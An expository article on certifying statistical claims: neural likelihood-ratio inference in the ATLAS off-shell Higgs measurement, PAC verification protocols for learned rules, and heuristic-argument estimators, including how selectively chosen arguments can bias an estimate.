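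Now suppose the ball also has speed and spin, which affect every later bounce. Two balls that reach the same nail by different routes then behave differently, and the calculation can't merge their paths. A detector simulator has this problem on a far larger scale. It follows particles through layers of material, where they scatter and produce new particles that do the same. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) points out that such a program still has a likelihood, an integral over all the paths a run could take. Nobody can evaluate this integral. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019) objects to the older name "likelihood-free inference" because most methods given that name try to estimate the likelihood.

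### The probability of a single run

The joint density of one full run is much easier to compute than the marginal density of the data. If a program records every random choice, it can multiply their probabilities, which for the board gives 1/1,048,576 for each path. The marginal density is the sum of the joint densities of all the runs that could have produced the data, and recording one run doesn't help much in computing that sum.

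Existing simulators can supply these records without being rewritten. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2018) describes how to do this for Sherpa, a simulator of particle collisions. Sherpa already had an interface for outside random-number generators, so the team rerouted its requests for random numbers to a probabilistic programming system, which could then treat the whole simulator as a probabilistic program. *Etalumis* (2019) applied this approach at a supercomputing centre.

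Sherpa draws only uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and its own code turns them into physical quantities. Every uniform draw has density 1, so the recorded draws have the same density in every run, and all the physics is in the code that transforms them. A joint density with the data also requires a formula for the probability of the final reading given the run. With that formula, random lower bounds on the marginal likelihood would work in principle, but an untrusted network would have to propose good values for every draw in a run.

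Physicists can also calculate some densities explicitly. Quantum theory gives a formula, the matrix element, for the collision itself, but nobody has a formula for how the detector then blurs the result. *Off-shell Higgs boson measurements* (2026) uses matrix-element calculations to reweight simulated events from one theory to another.

### Working without the sum

The traditional solution is to reduce each collision to one number, such as the total mass of the particles, and count how many collisions fall into each of a few bins. The simulator gives the expected count for each bin, and the observed count follows a Poisson distribution. If a theory predicts 4 collisions in a bin, the probability of seeing exactly 6 is e^−4 × 4^6/6!, or about 0.10, which a checker can confirm in one line. This method treats all collisions in a bin as identical and loses any information the summary leaves out.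 Using more numbers per collision soon becomes impractical, because 14 numbers with ten bins each give 10^14 bins, almost all of them empty.

Approximate Bayesian computation avoids calculating the likelihood. *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models* (Gutmann and Corander, 2015) describes the basic idea as looking for parameter values whose simulated data differ little from the real data. For a board with an unknown tilt, we would simulate many tilts and keep those that put the balls in roughly the right slots. Somebody has to decide how to measure the difference and how much of it to allow. Close matches also become rarer as the data get more detailed. If a simulated number is close enough one time in ten, 14 independent numbers are all close enough one time in 10^14. Gutmann and Corander cut the number of simulations by several orders of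 magnitude by modelling how the difference depends on the parameters and using that model to choose the next simulation, but somebody still has to make both decisions.

The newest methods train neural networks on simulated data to estimate the likelihood, or the ratio of two likelihoods. They are mainly useful where exact calculation is infeasible. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) notes that when the likelihood can be computed, people often prefer to use it directly, because doing so typically takes less computation to reach similar accuracy.

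### How a classifier finds a likelihood ratio

Suppose board A is fair and board B leans to the right, so that each bounce on B goes right with probability 0.6. If we simulate 100,000 balls on each, about 12,000 from A and 18,000 from B land in slot 12, so a ball in that slot came from B with probability of about 0.6. The odds, 18,000 to 12,000, or 1.5, estimate the likelihood ratio without our having to add up any paths. The exact ratio is 1.2^12 × 0.8^8, or 1.496.

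With 21 slots, a table of counts is enough. If each outcome consists of 14 continuous numbers, no two outcomes are alike, and a neural network has to take the place of the table. It receives an outcome x and returns a number s between 0 and 1. In training, the penalty is −log s if x came from B and −log(1 − s) if it came from A. With equal numbers of examples from each, the average penalty at x is proportional to

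−p_B(x) log s − p_A(x) log(1 − s),

where p_A and p_B are the two densities. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p_B(x)/s = p_A(x)/(1 − s), and therefore

s/(1 − s) = p_B(x)/p_A(x).

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. A classifier that minimises the penalty therefore gives the ratio of the two densities, even though nobody can compute the densities themselves. The ratio for several independent outcomes is the product of their individual ratios.

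If every simulated data set starts with a draw of the theory's unknown parameters from their prior, the same argument gives the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. But the derivation assumes unlimited simulated data and a network that reaches the minimum at every x. Neither is true in practice, and the penalty doesn't measure how far off a particular ratio is.

### Weighing a deficit of Higgs bosons

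ATLAS is one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Its physicists want to know the width of the Higgs boson, which is the natural spread in its mass. The faster a particle decays, the larger its width. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts a width of 4.1 MeV. The detector blurs masses by 1,500 to 3,000 MeV, so it can't measure a width this small directly.

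The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*, therefore measured the width indirectly. The number of Higgs bosons produced at their usual mass falls as the width increases, while the number produced far above that mass, or "off-shell", doesn't depend on the width. Comparing the two numbers gives the width, as long as no unknown particles affect one more than the other.

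The team looked for off-shell Higgs bosons that decay into four leptons, which here means electrons or muons. Other processes produce the same four particles, and in quantum mechanics such processes interfere with each other. The density of an event x is then proportional to

μ S(x) + √μ I(x) + B(x).

S is the contribution of the Higgs boson, B is the background, and I is the interference. The signal strength μ is 1 if the Standard Model is right and 0 if there are no off-shell Higgs bosons. The interference is mostly negative, so off-shell Higgs bosons show up as a deficit of events.

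Suppose S, I and B total 1, −2 and 4 events respectively. The expected count is then 3 at μ = 1, but 4 at both μ = 0 and μ = 4, so a plain count can't distinguish no off-shell production from four times the normal amount. The details of each event can help distinguish them, but which details matter most depends on μ, so no single summary is best for every value.

### What the networks had to learn

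The team described each event by 14 numbers, such as masses, angles and properties of the accompanying jets (sprays of particles). The formula already supplies the effect of μ, so the networks only had to estimate the ratio of each of eight simulated processes' densities to that of a fixed reference process. The reference density cancels when one compares two values of μ. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), the companion paper on the method, explains that this leaves a small number of fixed classifiers to validate. A single network covering every value of μ would be much harder to test. Keeping the known part of a theory explicit reduces what people have to take on trust, even when the rest is a network.

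The team trained the networks on about 3.1 million simulated events. For each ratio, they trained between 100 and 700 networks and averaged the results. They used the networks only for events that looked reasonably Higgs-like, and simply counted the rest by number of jets.

The analysis also has 127 nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the data but are not what the analysis aims to measure, such as a small error in the measured energy of jets. For each source of uncertainty, the team ran simulations with the quantity shifted up and down, and used further networks to estimate how the shift changes the density of each event. The analysis interpolates between these cases and assumes that the effects of different shifts multiply, because the simulations typically shift one quantity at a time. Most of these quantities have also been measured independently, and the analysis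 penalizes values that differ from those measurements.

For each value of μ, the analysis then uses the best-fitting nuisance parameters, so the score is a maximised likelihood rather than a marginal one.

### How much the histogram lost

The earlier analysis, *Evidence of off-shell Higgs boson production from ZZ leptonic decay channels* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2023), used the same collisions and event selection but relied on a histogram of a single summary statistic.

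| | Histogram | Neural ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for off-shell production, four leptons, expected | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Evidence for off-shell production, four leptons, observed | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Signal strength, four leptons, 68% interval | 0.02 to 2.00 | 0.33 to 1.62 |
| Evidence with a second decay channel added, expected | 2.2σ | 2.4σ |
| Evidence with a second decay channel added, observed | 3.3σ | 3.7σ |
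| Higgs width, both channels, 68% interval | 2.1 to 7.4 MeV | 2.4 to 7.0 MeV |

If there were no off-shell Higgs bosons, evidence of 0.8σ would turn up by chance in about one experiment in five, and 2.5σ in about one in 160. The observed 2.5σ was partly luck, though, since the team calculated that even if the Standard Model is right, a result this strong has only an 11 percent chance.

The expected figures, which come from simulated data, are a fairer comparison. In simple cases, significance grows with the square root of the amount of data. By that rule, raising the histogram's 0.5σ to 1.3σ would take about seven times as many collisions. The expected 68 percent interval for the signal strength improved much less, from 0–2.14 to 0.05–2.04. The combined results also improved less, because the second channel, in which two of the four leptons are invisible neutrinos, still used a histogram.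 Using an explicit likelihood therefore reduced sensitivity substantially for one question but only slightly for others.

Even the large figure reflects only the loss from reducing each event to one number and binning the numbers. The old histogram already used a neural network's output as its summary, so the figure doesn't show the loss from doing without neural networks. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference* includes a test of how much of this loss a better histogram could recover. On simulated data for a simplified version of the measurement, the team used a different summary for each value of μ, the networks' estimate of the likelihood ratio between that value and μ = 1. They sorted this summary into 15 to 90 bins and used the ordinary Poisson formula. With more bins, the sensitivity approached that of the full neural method, although very fine bins can make the result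 numerically unstable.

This arrangement is close to de Bruijn's. The network produces a summary, and the Poisson formula, which is correct for any summary, turns the counts into a likelihood. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* explains that a badly trained network then makes the analysis less sensitive but doesn't bias it. When the network's ratios are used directly as the likelihood, their errors can bias the answer. If the many-bin version works for a full analysis, most of the measured loss of sensitivity would come from the choice of histogram, not from requiring an explicit likelihood.

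A result from CMS, the rival detector at the same collider, also suggests this. According to the ATLAS team, CMS has improved its off-shell measurement with better summaries, more dimensions and narrower bins. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on particle physics analyses, quotes a CMS width of 2.9 MeV from four-lepton events, with a range of 1.2 to 5.2 MeV. The neural ATLAS analysis of four-lepton events gave a range of 1.4 to 6.7 MeV. This makes the gap between histograms and networks at ATLAS look less inevitable, though it doesn't prove that histograms can match networks, because the detectors differ and both ranges depend on chance.

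Bahl, Plehn and Schmal (2025), in *Unbinning global LHC analyses*, found that networks also outperform histograms in a combined analysis of four processes that each produce a pair of bosons. A talk by Spitzauer (2026) describes plans for a successor to the ATLAS measurement that would use a newer, larger dataset and neural ratios in both decay channels.

Cosmologists face the same choice. Galaxies grew out of small random differences in the density of the early Universe, so the likelihood of a map of galaxies is an integral over every possible starting arrangement. Cosmologists usually summarise the map, for example by how often two galaxies lie a given distance apart, and write down an approximate likelihood for the summary. SimBIG, a project that *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026) cites alongside the ATLAS papers, applies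 convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to the map itself. The networks can use patterns that the summary leaves out, but they can also pick up patterns that exist only in the simulator. Cosmologists can't check for this by repeating the experiment, because they have only one Universe to observe.

### Overconfident networks

The two boards show how a classifier can become too confident. A ball lands in slot 20 only if it bounces right every time. Among 100,000 simulated balls from each board, about four from the leaning board and probably none from the fair one would land there. The true likelihood ratio is 1.2^20, or about 38. But a network flexible enough to memorise the examples would learn that slot 20 always means the leaning board, and its estimate of this ratio would be close to infinite.

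The ATLAS team guarded against this by never letting a network score an event from its own training set, and by averaging many networks. They then tested the averages in several ways:

- Among simulated events with a score of 0.7, about 70 percent should come from the process in question.
- Weighting the events of one simulation by the estimated ratios should reproduce another simulation. The team compared many quantities, including some that the networks had not received as inputs.
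- A second network tried to tell the reweighted events from the real output of the simulator, and failed.
- The full analysis recovered the correct value of μ from simulated data over a wide range of values. It also did so when the team took the main background from a different simulator.

These are good tests, but they resemble software tests more than a proof. The team warns that the second network probes only a limited range of the possible events. The tests also give no bound on the error for a particular event.

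The confidence intervals have a similar weakness. To find out how much the score varies by chance, the team generated thousands of artificial experiments for each value of μ. It did this by reweighting one large sample with density ratios from the networks, so an error in the ratios could affect both the score and the standard for judging it. If the experiments had come straight from the simulator, the intervals would have been correct even with badly estimated ratios.

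Repeating such tests takes a lot of computing. *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) reports that each fit to the large simulated data sets used by ATLAS takes 10 to 20 hours of processor time and 100 to 500 gigabytes of memory. It also reports that even these data sets are small enough for random variation to shift the best-fitting value.

An independent check is possible when the exact answer is known. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (Bahl and Das, 2026) includes an example without a detector, for which the exact likelihood could be computed. In that example, networks trained in several rounds, with the simulations increasingly focused on parameter values that fit the observed data, were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than networks trained in a single round on the same number of simulated events. Examples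 with exact answers are necessarily simpler than the problems for which people need the networks.

None of this helps if the simulator is wrong. Suppose the real board is fair, but its worn nails send slightly more balls to the right. A perfectly trained classifier will then strongly favour the leaning board, and it will pass every test against simulated data. Misspecification can also come from a prior that excludes the true parameter values, and *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) calls priors a major source of it. ATLAS's main defences are nuisance parameters, which cover only errors that someone has thought of, and comparisons between simulated and real events. A histogram of the same simulated events would also be wrong, though it depends on fewer details of the simulation.

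### A test that works with any network

Some guarantees don't depend on the quality of the network. *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (Forré and Brenner, 2026) considers a choice between the Standard Model and one rival theory, both available only as simulators. For each real event, the computer simulates, say, 99 events from the Standard Model. A network scores each of the 100 events, and the test statistic E is 100 times the real event's share of the total score. If the real event scores 30 and the others score 1 each, E is 100 × 30/129, or about 23.

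If the Standard Model is true, the real event is a draw from the same distribution as the other 99. Each of the 100 events then has the same average share, 1/100, so the average of E is 1. This holds for any network whose scores aren't negative, even one that is useless or designed to mislead. By Markov's inequality, E reaches 100 at most 1 percent of the time.

The physicists can multiply the values of E over successive events, check the product after each event, and stop whenever they like. If the Standard Model is true, the probability that the product ever exceeds 100 is still at most 1 percent. A good network makes the product grow quickly when the rival theory is true. If the scores are the exact likelihood ratios and the number of simulated events is large, the product is close to the likelihood ratio itself. A bad network makes the test less likely to reject a false theory, but the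 1 percent bound still holds.

This takes the network out of the trusted base. A checker needs the network's scores, a few lines of arithmetic and its own random numbers for the simulations. It must draw those numbers after the network is fixed. *Amortized Simulation-Based Frequentist Inference for Tractable and Intractable Likelihoods* (Al Kadhim, Prosper and Prosper, 2023) describes a method with a related guarantee for ranges of parameter values, which also requires a high-fidelity simulator.

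The simulator stays in the trusted base, and it is too long for anyone to read in an afternoon. The test by Forré and Brenner also requires a Standard Model prediction with no free parameters, but the ATLAS measurement has 127 nuisance parameters. With enough data, the test would reject a correct theory if the jet energies were set slightly wrong.

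## Verifying a learner's claim with less data than learning takes

The certificates described so far assume that both sides have the same data, but often only the party making the claim has enough. Suppose a company sells a rule that predicts from a blood test whether a patient will respond to a drug. The company says it studied a million patients and that no other rule of this kind does much better. A hospital that wants to check the claim has data on only a few thousand patients.

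Even with a cryptographic proof that the company ran its program correctly, the rule could be poor. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that the company could have used skewed data, or a program that got stuck on a poor rule. They propose a framework called PAC verification, in which the hospital uses data from its own patients to check the rule directly. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning from examples.

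### The claim and the two parties

A learner and a verifier each draw independent samples from the same unknown distribution. A sample is a case x, such as a blood test result, with a yes-or-no label y, such as whether the patient responded. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts y from x, and its error L(h) is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Both sides agree in advance on a class H of hypotheses. If L(H) is the lowest error in the class, the learner's claim is

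L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

The two sides exchange messages, and then the verifier either outputs a hypothesis or rejects. A protocol has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the learner follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier outputs a hypothesis that satisfies the inequality.
- Soundness: whatever the learner does, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier outputs a hypothesis that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

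Goldwasser and colleagues also require that the verifier and an honest learner both finish in reasonable time.

### One error rate is cheap to check

The hospital can easily estimate the error of the company's rule by trying it on n of its own patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed error rate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, this gives

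n = ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,060.

The number is the same whether the rule is a single cut-off or a network with a trillion weights. But the company must commit to a rule before it sees these patients' records, because a rule that had memorised them would look perfect.

Checking a claim of no errors takes even fewer samples. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a calculation showing that ln(1/δ)/g samples are enough to catch an error rate of g with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 5 percent and 99 percent confidence, 93 samples are enough.

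If the hospital knew that some rule in the class was perfect, it could stop here, since any rule with a low error would be close to the best. But usually nobody knows how good the best rule is. An error of 15 percent might be close to the best possible for this disease, or another rule in the same class might have an error of 5 percent.

The hospital could try every rule in the class on its own patients, but with enough rules, some will look good by luck. Up to 2^1000 yes-or-no rules can be written as programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. To be 99% sure that every estimate is within 0.05, the hospital has to make the chance of a bad estimate for each rule 2^1000 times smaller than if it were testing only one. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of ln(2 × 2^1000/0.01)/0.005, or about 140,000.

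For infinite classes, the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, replaces the number of bits. Finding a nearly best hypothesis takes a number of samples proportional to d/ε², while checking the error of one hypothesis takes a number proportional to 1/ε². The difference may be smaller when the verifier also has to check that no other hypothesis in the class is much better.

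### A certificate that every rule is bad

Goldwasser and colleagues have the learner send a "certificate of loss", which shows that every hypothesis in the class makes many errors. Suppose each hypothesis is a rule that predicts a patient will respond if a blood marker is at or above some cut-off. The company's rule puts the cut-off at 11 and is wrong for 12 percent of patients. Half of these patients are below 11 but respond, and the other half are at 11 or above but don't.

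The certificate consists of these two groups. A cut-off below 11 is wrong about all the high non-responders, and a cut-off of 11 or more is wrong about all the low responders. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about at least 6 percent of patients, and the hospital can check this by estimating the sizes of the two groups.

The best cut-off could still have an error anywhere between 6 and 12 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a certificate always exists for at least half of the lowest possible error. The verifier can therefore rule out a hypothesis whose error is much more than twice the lowest possible, but not one that is only somewhat worse than the best.

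With a single cut-off, learning the cut-off takes no more samples than checking the certificate, so the certificate saves no samples. But suppose there are 10,000 genetic groups, each with its own cut-off. The number of samples needed for learning grows in proportion to the number of groups, d. The certificate lists two sets of patients for each group, with the share of all patients that each set contains. The verifier checks the whole list at once with an identity test, which needs only about √d samples to determine whether they come from a fully specified distribution.

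A simple identity test counts the pairs of patients who fall in the same group. Suppose the claim is that patients are spread evenly over the 10,000 groups. A thousand random patients form 499,500 pairs, so about 50 pairs should share a group. If the patients are instead spread evenly over only half of the groups, about 100 pairs should. The hospital can tell the difference even though it has seen no patients from most of the groups.

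Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without a certificate, finding a hypothesis with at most twice the lowest error in the class still takes about d samples, and so does estimating that lowest error. The saving therefore doesn't come from accepting the larger error.

### Removing the factor of two

Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor for a related class, in which a rule predicts "yes" when x falls in any of up to d intervals. Their protocol has three steps:

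1. The learner divides the scale into d/ε cells, each containing a share ε/d of the cases, and sends a table of how many cases in each cell have each label.
2. The verifier uses an identity test to check the table against its own samples.
3. The verifier finds the best set of intervals for the table, which takes no more data.

The table is detailed enough because d intervals have only 2d ends, which fall in at most 2d cells, and those cells together contain at most a fraction 2ε of the cases. The verifier needs about √d/ε^2.5 samples. But the honest learner needs a number of samples that grows with d², far more than ordinary learning takes, because its table has to be accurate enough to pass the test.

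Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduced the number of examples the verifier needs to about √d/ε², which is the best possible. Their verifier tests only whether the learner's description of the distribution gives roughly the right error for every hypothesis in the class, not whether it is right in every respect. They assume for simplicity that an honest learner knows the distribution exactly.

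They also cover rules made of k separate rectangles in two or more dimensions, but the saving is mostly theoretical. The bound grows as k^(6/7) (log k)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a million rectangles in the plane, k^(6/7) is about 139,000, but (log k)² is about 190, which more than cancels the saving.

### At most a square root

In 2023, Mutreja and Shafer proved that the verifier always needs at least about √d/ε² samples, which ruled out the possibility that about log d would be enough for some classes. Their proof starts with d equally common cases that the class can label in every possible way. In one scenario, every label is a fair coin toss, so every hypothesis has an error of 1/2. In the other, each case's label is slightly biased towards "yes" or "no", and the hypothesis that picks the likelier label for every case has an error of 1/2 − ε.

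If the directions of the leanings are random, the verifier can't learn which world it is in from cases it sees only once. It needs repeats, which are rare until it has drawn about √d samples. What the learner says doesn't help either, because a dishonest learner in the second world can behave exactly like an honest one in the first.

A square-root reduction is still large. Ignoring constant factors, a class with a VC dimension of a billion takes about 400 billion samples to learn at ε = 0.05, while a verifier might need only 13 million, though that is still a lot for a hospital.

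For some classes, verifying a claim takes almost as much data as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one with about d² possible cases and randomly chosen hypotheses, each predicting "yes" for exactly half of the cases. Suppose the true label is always "yes". Every hypothesis is then wrong on half of the cases, and the best one is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To check that a hypothesis is nearly the best, the verifier has to know a lot about how common the cases are. That takes about d samples, roughly as many as learning, however much data the learner has. Scientific theories are not random functions, but the example shows that saving data through verification depends on some structure in the class that can be used in a certificate.

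### Questions with known answers

The verifier can do better if each case always has the same label and the learner can find any case's label on request, for instance by running an experiment. The verifier sends the learner a list of cases, including some whose labels it already knows. If the learner can't tell which cases those are and lies about 5 percent of the list, 93 known cases give the verifier a 99 percent chance of catching a lie.

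Goldwasser and colleagues use this trick for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. Cryptographers widely assume that nobody can learn this class efficiently from random samples alone, so the learner has to choose its own cases, but the verifier still needs only random samples.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea. One of its protocols covers functions that depend on only k of n variables, such as a trait that depends on five genes out of 20,000. The verifier needs the same number of samples however large n is. Since the number a learner needs grows only with log n, the protocol saves few samples unless n is enormous.

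They also prove that for any class, about 1/ε labelled examples are enough if the honest learner has unlimited computing power. This doesn't contradict the √d bound, whose proof needs labels that vary at random for the same case. But the honest learner may have to search the whole class for the best hypothesis, which is impractical for 2^1000 programs, and then prove that it did so with an interactive proof related to the ones for counts. Gur and colleagues say that the model becomes trivial when the honest learner's computing power is unlimited.

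### A certificate for every hospital

In an interactive protocol, the learner has to answer each verifier's questions separately. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes certificates that a learner publishes once and anyone can check on their own data.

They consider algorithms that learn by querying averages over the distribution, each to within a tolerance τ. Many common methods work this way, including gradient descent, which repeatedly estimates which small change to a model would reduce its average error. Each query depends on the earlier answers, so a learner that keeps using the same data can end up fitting patterns that are there only by chance. The best known methods need about √k/τ² samples to answer k such queries reliably.

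The certificate is the list of answers. A hospital reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover all k questions, then checks every answer on its own patients. Because the certificate fixed the questions before the hospital used its data, about log(k)/τ² samples are enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a million answers to within 0.05 with 99 percent confidence takes about 3,800 patients, compared with 1,060 for a single answer.

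If the check succeeds, the result is valid for that hospital's patients, even if the company collected its data somewhere else. But the hospital has to repeat the whole computation, and the certificate proves only what the algorithm guarantees. Many popular algorithms aren't guaranteed to come close to the best hypothesis in a class. Ngo and Kim show that verifying near-optimality in this way takes a number of questions exponential in √d. The logarithm of that number is again about √d, so the hospital can't avoid the lower bound.

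*Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) leaves open how many samples a verifier needs. It suggests that cryptographic commitments could replace some of them, though the messages would be longer.

### From error rates to theories

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that PAC verification could make some kinds of scientific study cheaper to replicate, because the second team would need less new data than a full repeat takes. This would be useful even if it worked only for simple statistical claims, though scoring theories is harder.

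Both sides have to fix the class of theories in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover theories outside it. For short, readable theories, the main obstacle may be finding the best program, or proving that someone has found it, rather than getting enough data. About 140,000 samples are enough to compare all the 1,000-bit programs, and under the square-root limit, verification could reduce this by a factor of about 30 at most. The efficient protocols cover much simpler classes, such as cut-offs and intervals.

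The results also require independent samples from a single distribution. Data from successive days of an epidemic, for example, are not independent. People often want a theory because it should hold in conditions nobody has observed, such as a drug dose that no patient has taken. A verifier whose samples all come from the usual doses can't test whether the theory holds at a new one.

Checking a theory's error rate also doesn't establish its likelihood. Hoeffding's inequality works for error rates because each prediction is either right or wrong, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. If theories must give every outcome a probability of at least 0.001, each observation can lower the log score by up to 6.9 nats. Estimating a theory's average log score to within 0.05 nats then takes about 50,000 samples, compared with 1,060 for estimating an error rate to within 0.05. An error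 of 0.05 nats per observation is still large, because it adds up over many observations. The estimate would also measure how well the theory predicts new data, which is different from its marginal likelihood.

The verifier checks only predictions. Like the statistical checks on programs written by language models, it can't distinguish between two theories that propose different causes but make the same predictions. It could correctly accept either as the best in its class.

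## Heuristic arguments as certificates for estimates

A verifier with little data can check a theory's predictions but not its marginal likelihood, and bounds on the marginal likelihood, especially upper bounds, are often infeasible to prove. A weaker certificate that gives reasons for an estimate might still be useful, if a small program could check those reasons and anyone could later add one that changes the estimate.

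Mathematicians already reason this way informally. About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would be true for about N/(ln N)² of the numbers up to N. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) shows how further observations improve the estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

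Heuristic arguments start from the presumption of independence, the habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety, wanted to turn this habit into a formal system with rules that a program can apply.

### Estimating a count without counting

Take a formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses, each with three different variables, such as "x1 or not x5 or x9". An assignment violates a clause only if all three parts are false, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses are unrelated, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

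2^20 × (7/8)^80 ≈ 24.

But the clauses share variables. They have 240 places for 20 variables, so each variable appears 12 times on average. Suppose someone points out that x1 appears ten times as "x1" and twice as "not x1". If x1 is true, ten of these clauses hold automatically, and each of the other two holds with probability 3/4. If x1 is false, two hold automatically and each of the other ten has probability 3/4. The probability that all twelve hold is therefore

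½ × (3/4)^2 + ½ × (3/4)^10 ≈ 0.309.

Treating the twelve clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)^12, or about 0.201. The argument raises the estimate by a factor of 1.54, from 24 to 37. If x1 had appeared six times unnegated and six times negated, the same calculation would have lowered the estimate from 24 to 21.

A small checker can confirm every step by counting the appearances of x1, checking that the rules allow this kind of correction, and repeating the arithmetic. But it can't confirm that the estimate includes every relevant argument. Suppose eight of the 80 clauses contain the same three variables, one for each combination of "not". Every assignment violates one of these clauses, so the formula has no solutions. The argument about x1 is still correct, so the checker still accepts the estimate of 37.

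A certified exact count would make the estimate unnecessary for 20 variables. With thousands of variables, an exact count may be infeasible, but the estimate takes hardly more work than it does for 20.

### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the expression's value. It must return a guess even if it gets no arguments.

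Proved bounds alone are a poor basis for such guesses. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more than that. An estimator that takes the midpoint of the proved bounds gives each of the four possible combinations of values a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be true.

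Christiano and colleagues propose six requirements:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- Once someone supplies a proof that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate can't be negative, whatever other arguments the estimator has.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
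- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator that met all six. They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a correct argument has made the estimate worse.

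A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. The first estimate for the 80-clause formula passes a simple version of this test. If coin tosses decide which appearances of x1 carry a "not", the correction factor for x1 averages exactly 1, so nobody could have known in advance whether to expect more or fewer than 24 solutions.

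### A square with a negative average

The 2022 paper's best attempt, cumulant propagation, goes through a calculation step by step and estimates the average of each intermediate value and the correlations among these values. An argument is a list of correlations to track, and the estimator treats all others as zero.

This breaks the requirement about proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1. The argument lists a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but doesn't list the one between X and Z. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

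1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

The average of a square cannot be negative. Two variables that are both so strongly correlated with Y must also be correlated with each other. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for their missing covariance would give a sensible answer of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can repair simple cases like this one, but for correlations among many variables they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative result with zero would violate the rule about sums and discard information the estimator had accumulated.

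They believe that a closely related flaw produces probabilities below 0 or above 1 for logical circuits. Those values are obviously wrong, but a missing correlation can just as easily turn a probability of 0.1 into 0.3, which looks reasonable.

### Choosing which arguments to show

The freedom to choose arguments is more dangerous if the prover wants a particular answer. Suppose each variable in the 80-clause formula appears exactly 12 times, with the following split between plain and negated appearances:

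| Split | Number of variables | Factor for each variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 2 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 9 and 3 | 2 | 1.23 |
| 8 and 4 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 7 and 5 | 8 | 0.92 |
| 6 and 6 | 5 | 0.88 |

The simplest way to combine these corrections is to treat them as independent and multiply them. A prover can then get a high estimate of 64 by mentioning only the seven variables in the first three rows, or a low estimate of 7 by mentioning only the other thirteen. Using all twenty gives 18. Each argument is correct, so a checker that examines them one at a time would accept any selection.

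Here the remedy is easy, because the checker can require a correction for every variable. But in general, nobody can list all the relevant arguments. For example, the sum of a million numbers, each 1 or −1 with no known pattern, is typically within a thousand or so of zero. A prover who reveals only the positive numbers can push the estimate to about 500,000.

Letting an opponent reply doesn't reliably fix this. Christiano and colleagues consider numbers that are 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that they average zero. Suppose two debaters take turns revealing one number each, one to raise the estimate of the sum and the other to lower it. Every round adds 2 and subtracts 1, so after a thousand rounds the estimate is a thousand too high, only because each upward argument moves it further than each downward one. Proved bounds don't always help either. The 2022 paper constructs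 a quantity between −1 and 1 for which new arguments can keep moving the estimate back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

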